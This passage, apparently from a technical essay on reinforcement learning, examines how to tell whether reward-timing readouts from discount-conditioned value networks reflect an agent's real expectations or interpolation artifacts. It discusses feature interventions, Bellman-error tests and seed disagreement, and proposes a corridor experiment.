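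The current evidence supports describing the timelines as the retrained network's predictions, but not as the original agent's beliefs. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the timing information inside an agent and see whether its behaviour changes. They would have to make the change earlier in the network than its final outputs, because rearranging those outputs without altering their total can't affect the agent's choice.

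Breakout would be a good game for testing whether the agent uses this timing information, because the paddle has to meet the ball at the right moment and a reward usually follows soon after. Suppose altering some features shifted the next predicted reward from 15 steps away to 10. If the paddle also moved earlier, the agent would probably be using the timing information to play. If only the prediction changed, the timeline would more likely be a by-product of the outputs that the researchers added.

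## How can an artifact be told from an expectation?

The most direct test is to change the timing information inside an agent, as in the Breakout experiment above. The table ranks this and the other tests roughly by how strongly passing each one supports a statement such as "the agent expects a reward in 20 steps".

| Test | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's timing features | Access to the agent's internal activity, and a task where timing matters | Timing information the agent doesn't use | Whether the reward really comes then |
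| Move the reward to another known delay | Control of the environment, and retraining | Delays set by the architecture or input scale | Whether the agent uses the timing |
| Compare values at withheld discounts with real returns | A simulator that can restart from saved states | Inaccurate values | Small value errors that cause large timing errors |
| Rebuild the value from a trained discount | Complete recorded runs | Values at two discounts that don't fit together | Mistakes about the reward that both discounts share |
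| Temporal-difference errors at withheld discounts | Stored transitions | Values that don't fit together from one state to the next | Errors that change slowly between states |
| Shape constraints | A known lower limit on rewards | Impossible value curves | Possible curves that are wrong |
| Disagreement across seeds | Several trained networks | Predictions that depend on chance | Errors that all the networks make |

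### Changing the agent's timing features

One way to run this test is to record the agent's internal activity in many states 20 steps before a reward and in many states 10 steps before one, then subtract the 20-step average from the 10-step average. The experimenter adds this difference to the agent's activity in a state 20 steps before the reward, checks that the readout falls to about 10, and sees whether the agent acts differently. Adding a random vector of the same size serves as a control, because any large disturbance can change behaviour.

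The push also makes the state look more valuable. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.818 from 20 steps away and 0.904 from 10, so the agent might be reacting to the higher value rather than the shorter delay. To rule this out, the experimenter can compare a reward of 1 after 20 steps with a reward of 0.904 after 10, which are both worth 0.818. If swapping the features of these two situations changes when the agent acts, a difference in value at γ = 0.99 can't be the reason.

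A negative result is harder to interpret. The agent may store the same information in several places, so changing one copy has no effect.

### Moving the reward

A designer who controls the environment can place a reward at a known delay, train the network, and read out the delay. Moving the reward 10 steps later and retraining should move the readout by 10 steps. Doubling the reward or switching the network's input from γ to τ should leave the readout unchanged, since neither changes when the reward comes.

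Another useful test is to move the reward without retraining or giving the agent any sign of the change. An expectation should then stay at the old delay, because the agent has had no chance to learn the new one. A network trained after the move on the agent's frozen features would predict the new delay.

### Withholding a band of discounts

Comparing the network's values in a withheld band with Monte Carlo returns shows how large the error is. Two other networks help to explain the error, a fixed-discount network trained at a discount from that band and a conditioned network trained with no band withheld. If all three are inaccurate, the horizon is probably hard to learn in that environment. If only the original network is inaccurate, the gap in its training is the likely cause.

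Comparing predicted values with real returns is important because wrong values can look normal. In *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models*, Duan, He and colleagues (2025) tested a driving agent on combinations of vehicles it had never seen in training. Its predicted values stayed close to those for familiar traffic, whether a run succeeded or failed.

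The experimenter should choose the pass mark in advance. *Acquiring Human-Like Data-Efficient Mechanics Prediction from Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, freezes a trained agent, tests it on a dense grid of unseen physical parameters, and counts a prediction as successful if R² is at least 0.90. Unlike correlation, R² penalises predictions that are consistently too high or too low. But an R² of 0.90 allows a typical error of about a third of the standard deviation of the true values, which is too large for most timing readouts.

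Squared error alone can favour a network that outputs a constant, so a report should also include a measure of ranking. *V₀* (2026), which presents a value model for language-model policies, gives the share of pairs the model ranks correctly alongside its squared error on held-out samples.

Testing consecutive states also helps in judging timing. Besides their main evaluation, Sherstan and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations from each state early in one Centipede episode. Such data can show whether a timing readout falls by one with each step.

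### Temporal-difference errors at withheld discounts

When the environment can't be restarted, stored transitions still provide a temporal-difference error at any discount, including those withheld from training. In a deterministic environment, correct values make every error zero. With random transitions, even correct values produce errors, so the network with the lowest squared error may not be the most accurate.

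Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability. B then gives a reward of 10, C gives nothing, and the run ends. At γ = 0.9, the correct values are 4.5 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C, and the mean squared error is 10.1. A network that outputs 7.76 for B and 2.24 for C has a mean squared error of 5.6. Its error is lower because bringing the values of B and C closer together reduces the random variation in A's target.

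van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, avoid this by averaging errors without squaring them. They multiply each error by the difference between two candidates' values, so that errors of opposite sign don't simply cancel. In the example, the wrong network's error is 2.24 at B and −2.24 at C. Its values differ from the correct ones by −2.24 and 2.24, so both products are −5.0 and the average reveals the mistake. The correct network's products average zero. The method needs at least one candidate that is close to the truth. At a withheld discount, the candidates could be the conditioned network's output and an interpolation between fixed-discount heads.

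### Why small errors don't guarantee accurate values

Even without random noise, values can be far off when the Bellman error is small. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) studied this error, which is the temporal-difference error in a state averaged over chance, in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*. Apart from its sign, it equals the value error in that state minus γ times the expected value error in the next state. If every value is 100 too high at γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is only 100 − 99 = 1. A network whose values are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low has a Bellman error of about the same size. At this discount, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error from 0.5 to 100.

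The second part of the objection concerns missing data. If the data contains a step from one state to another but no steps onward from the second, the network's error on that step can be zero even when its values for both states are wrong, as long as the two values are consistent with each other.

Fujimoto and colleagues found both problems in simulated robot tasks, where deterministic motion allowed them to compute Bellman errors exactly. They compared a method that directly minimises the error with fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly trains towards targets from an older copy of the network. These are the results for a humanoid robot, with training data from the noisiest version of its policy:

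| Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error, relative to the average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Direct minimisation | 0.07 | 63% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 484 | 10% |

The method with a Bellman error thousands of times larger had the more accurate values.

The objection is especially serious at long horizons, because the possible value error grows in proportion to τ. A Bellman error of 0.01 in every state allows a value error of up to 1 at γ = 0.99 and up to 10 at γ = 0.999. The same Bellman error is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy at a longer, untrained horizon.

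Timing errors can also be very hard to detect. Suppose a network predicts a single reward of 1 five steps too late in every state, so its value is γᵈ⁺⁵ when the true delay is d. Each value is still γ times the next one, so the temporal-difference error is zero at every step until the reward arrives. At γ = 0.99, the error on that last step is 0.049, which would mostly disappear in an average over the run.

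One reply to the objection is that Fujimoto and colleagues themselves found a strong correlation between Bellman error and value error when the data comes from the policy being evaluated and the same algorithm trained all the networks. The other is that earlier studies measured Bellman error badly. In *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) removed random noise by training a second network to predict each candidate's average target. They then measured how far the candidate was from that prediction.

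They used this to choose the best five policies from up to 100 candidates in each of four Atari games. On a scale from 0% for the five worst to 100% for the five best, their method scored between 65% and 95%, compared with 47% to 87% for ordinary squared errors. The method took nearly a week per dataset on six graphics processors, and it needs varied data and some candidates with low Bellman errors. In a small test problem where all the candidates had high errors, the one with the lowest error earned 0.185, while the best earned 0.953.

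These replies justify using Bellman errors to compare similar networks, but not to establish that one network's values are accurate. A much larger error at a withheld discount than at the trained discounts on either side is a sign that the values there may be unreliable, but a similar error is only weak evidence that they are reliable.

Adding up the errors over a complete run gives much more information than squaring them one by one. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) show in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* that on a deterministic chain without discounting, the value error is exactly the sum of the later one-step errors. Over 100 steps, errors of typical size 0.01 add up to about 0.1 if their signs are random, but to 1 if their signs are all the same. With discounting, the errors weighted by 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to the return minus the predicted value. This is again a comparison with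 real returns, so random environments need many runs.

### Do the values at two discounts fit together?

The exact identity relating values at two discounts provides another test. Over a complete run, the experimenter can use it to calculate the value at a withheld discount from the network's values at a trained one, then compare the result with the network's direct output. Over a single step, the test adds little, because the identity's error is the difference between the temporal-difference errors at the two discounts.

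The network that places the reward five steps too late fails this test. From 20 steps away, it directly outputs 0.277 at γ = 0.95, but its values at γ = 0.90 imply 0.212. A network whose only error was values 5% too high at every discount would pass, but that error cancels in the ratio readout.

The identity can also distinguish an artifact from a mistaken expectation. If it holds in every state, the values at both discounts are the exact values of a single set of rewards, though these may not be the real rewards. Suppose an agent learned that a reward comes after 15 steps, and the experimenter then moves it to 20. The agent's outdated values don't match the new returns, but they are still consistent across discounts. An interpolation error usually makes the values inconsistent across discounts.

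Passing a check of the identity is weaker evidence if training already enforced that identity. This was the case for the jumpy world model of Farebrother and colleagues, so they had good reason to check its predictions against real runs.

In *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021), Filos, Vértes and colleagues use a similar idea at a single discount. They run a learned model of the environment forward by different numbers of steps, add the value estimate for the final state, and measure how much the results disagree. In a one-dimensional example, the estimates agreed at states used in training and disagreed elsewhere. A discount-conditioned network allows the same comparison, since its values at several trained discounts each imply a value at the withheld one.

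The shape constraints for non-negative rewards are easier to check, because this takes only the network's outputs for one state. But a curve with the five-step error still satisfies them, since γᵈ⁺⁵ is the correct value curve for a reward five steps later.

### Do networks disagree when they are wrong?

Another common test is to train several copies of a network from different random seeds and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that this works only if the copies respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, which researchers have to check in each case.

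Agreement between models is sometimes a sign that their outputs are reliable. In *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026), three copies of a generative model agreed on valid conditions and disagreed on invalid ones. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that agreement between image classifiers predicted their performance on unfamiliar data well, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979 on two datasets.

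The evidence is less encouraging for networks that predict continuous quantities, as value networks do. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to predict how a car's bumper beam deforms. Nine had almost identical average errors on new simulations, between 2.45% and 2.50%, but the range of their predictions greatly understated the real error. Rocha and colleagues tested ensembles far from their training data on a wave whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. Someone who knew the exact rule could answer 56.3% of the distant queries, but the ensembles were confidently wrong on those queries.

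Copies of a network trained from different seeds can give the same wrong answer because they share an architecture. In the same paper's x² example, a ReLU network that continued its slope beyond the training data would predict about 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and another seed would probably predict much the same. The sigmoid network levelled off. Changing the activation function or the input scale therefore reveals errors that changing the seed may not. Disagreement between seeds is a useful warning, but agreement is poor evidence that a value at an untrained horizon is right.

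### A proposed corridor experiment

The design proposed below combines these tests. It has no results. An agent walks along a corridor, one cell per step, to a single reward of 1 that ends the run. From a cell where the reward is d steps away, the true value is γᵈ, so it can be computed without simulations. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues also test on a chain of states whose values are known exactly.

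| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Cells tested | Rewards 0 to 40 steps away, with the main test at 20 |
| State input | A one-hot cell number, which contains no distances |
| Trained discounts | γ from 0 to 0.9 (1 to 10 steps) and from 0.975 to 0.99 (40 to 100 steps) |
| Withheld band | Everything between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.975 |
| Test discounts | γ = 0.933, 0.95 and 0.967 (15, 20 and 30 steps) |
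| Networks | Ten seeds each with γ, τ or both as input |
| Comparisons | The same networks trained without a gap, and fixed-discount networks at the three test discounts |

The main readout uses the ratio of the values at γ = 0.95, which is withheld, and γ = 0.975, which is trained. If a network is exact at the trained discounts but follows a straight line across the gap, it gives these delays:

| True delay | Readout with a straight line in γ | Readout with a straight line in τ |
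|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 8 steps | 18 steps |
| 20 steps | 12 steps | 29 steps |
| 30 steps | 14 steps | 36 steps |

Both readouts rise by the wrong amount when the reward moves further away, but a test that checks only the direction of change would pass them. At the main test cell, the straight line in γ gives a value 0.084 too high at γ = 0.95, but the temporal-difference error there has a magnitude of only 0.008.

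A network passes if it meets all of these criteria:

- Its values are within 2.5% of the truth at the test discounts and at γ = 0.975, in every cell. This keeps the main readout within 2 steps even if the two errors have opposite signs.
- The readout falls by between 0.9 and 1.1 steps for each step the agent takes.
- After retraining with the reward 10 cells nearer or further away, the readout at the main test cell is within 2 steps of 10 or 30.
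- Doubling the reward or changing the discount input moves the readout by less than 2 steps.

The shape constraints are unusually strong in this corridor because it has a single reward. The average delay is 20 steps on both sides of the gap and can never fall as γ rises, so it must also be 20 inside the gap. Testing the networks on a second corridor with several rewards would show how they perform without this advantage.

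In the final stage, which tests the agent, all the cells look the same and the agent has a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next. After a tone, the agent has to wait 20 steps and then press a button for the reward. Pressing early ends the run without a reward. The experimenter freezes the trained agent, trains a discount-conditioned network on its memory, and finds a change to the memory that moves the readout from 15 steps remaining to 10. If the agent uses that information, this change should make it press about 5 steps early. To pass, the change must shift the press by at least 4 steps, and random changes of the same size must shift it by less than 1.

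| Pattern of results | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The fixed-discount networks fail too | The values are hard to learn here, so the test can't isolate the effect of the gap |
| Only the networks trained with a gap fail | The delay is an interpolation artifact |
| Networks given γ read about 12 steps and those given τ about 29 | The input scale determines the delay |
| The readout is about 20 steps in every cell | The network has learned an average and ignores the state |
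| The ratio readout passes, but the slope at γ = 0.95 gives the wrong delay | The output has a ripple too small to notice in the values |
| After the reward moves without retraining, the values fit together but don't match the returns | The expectation is real but out of date |
| Every value and timing test passes, but the agent presses at the usual time | The readout is accurate, but there is no evidence that the agent uses it |

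If the last pattern appears, the agent could still be using the timing, because a second copy of the count could keep the button press on schedule. The experimenter should repeat the test with changes to other parts of the memory before ruling this out.
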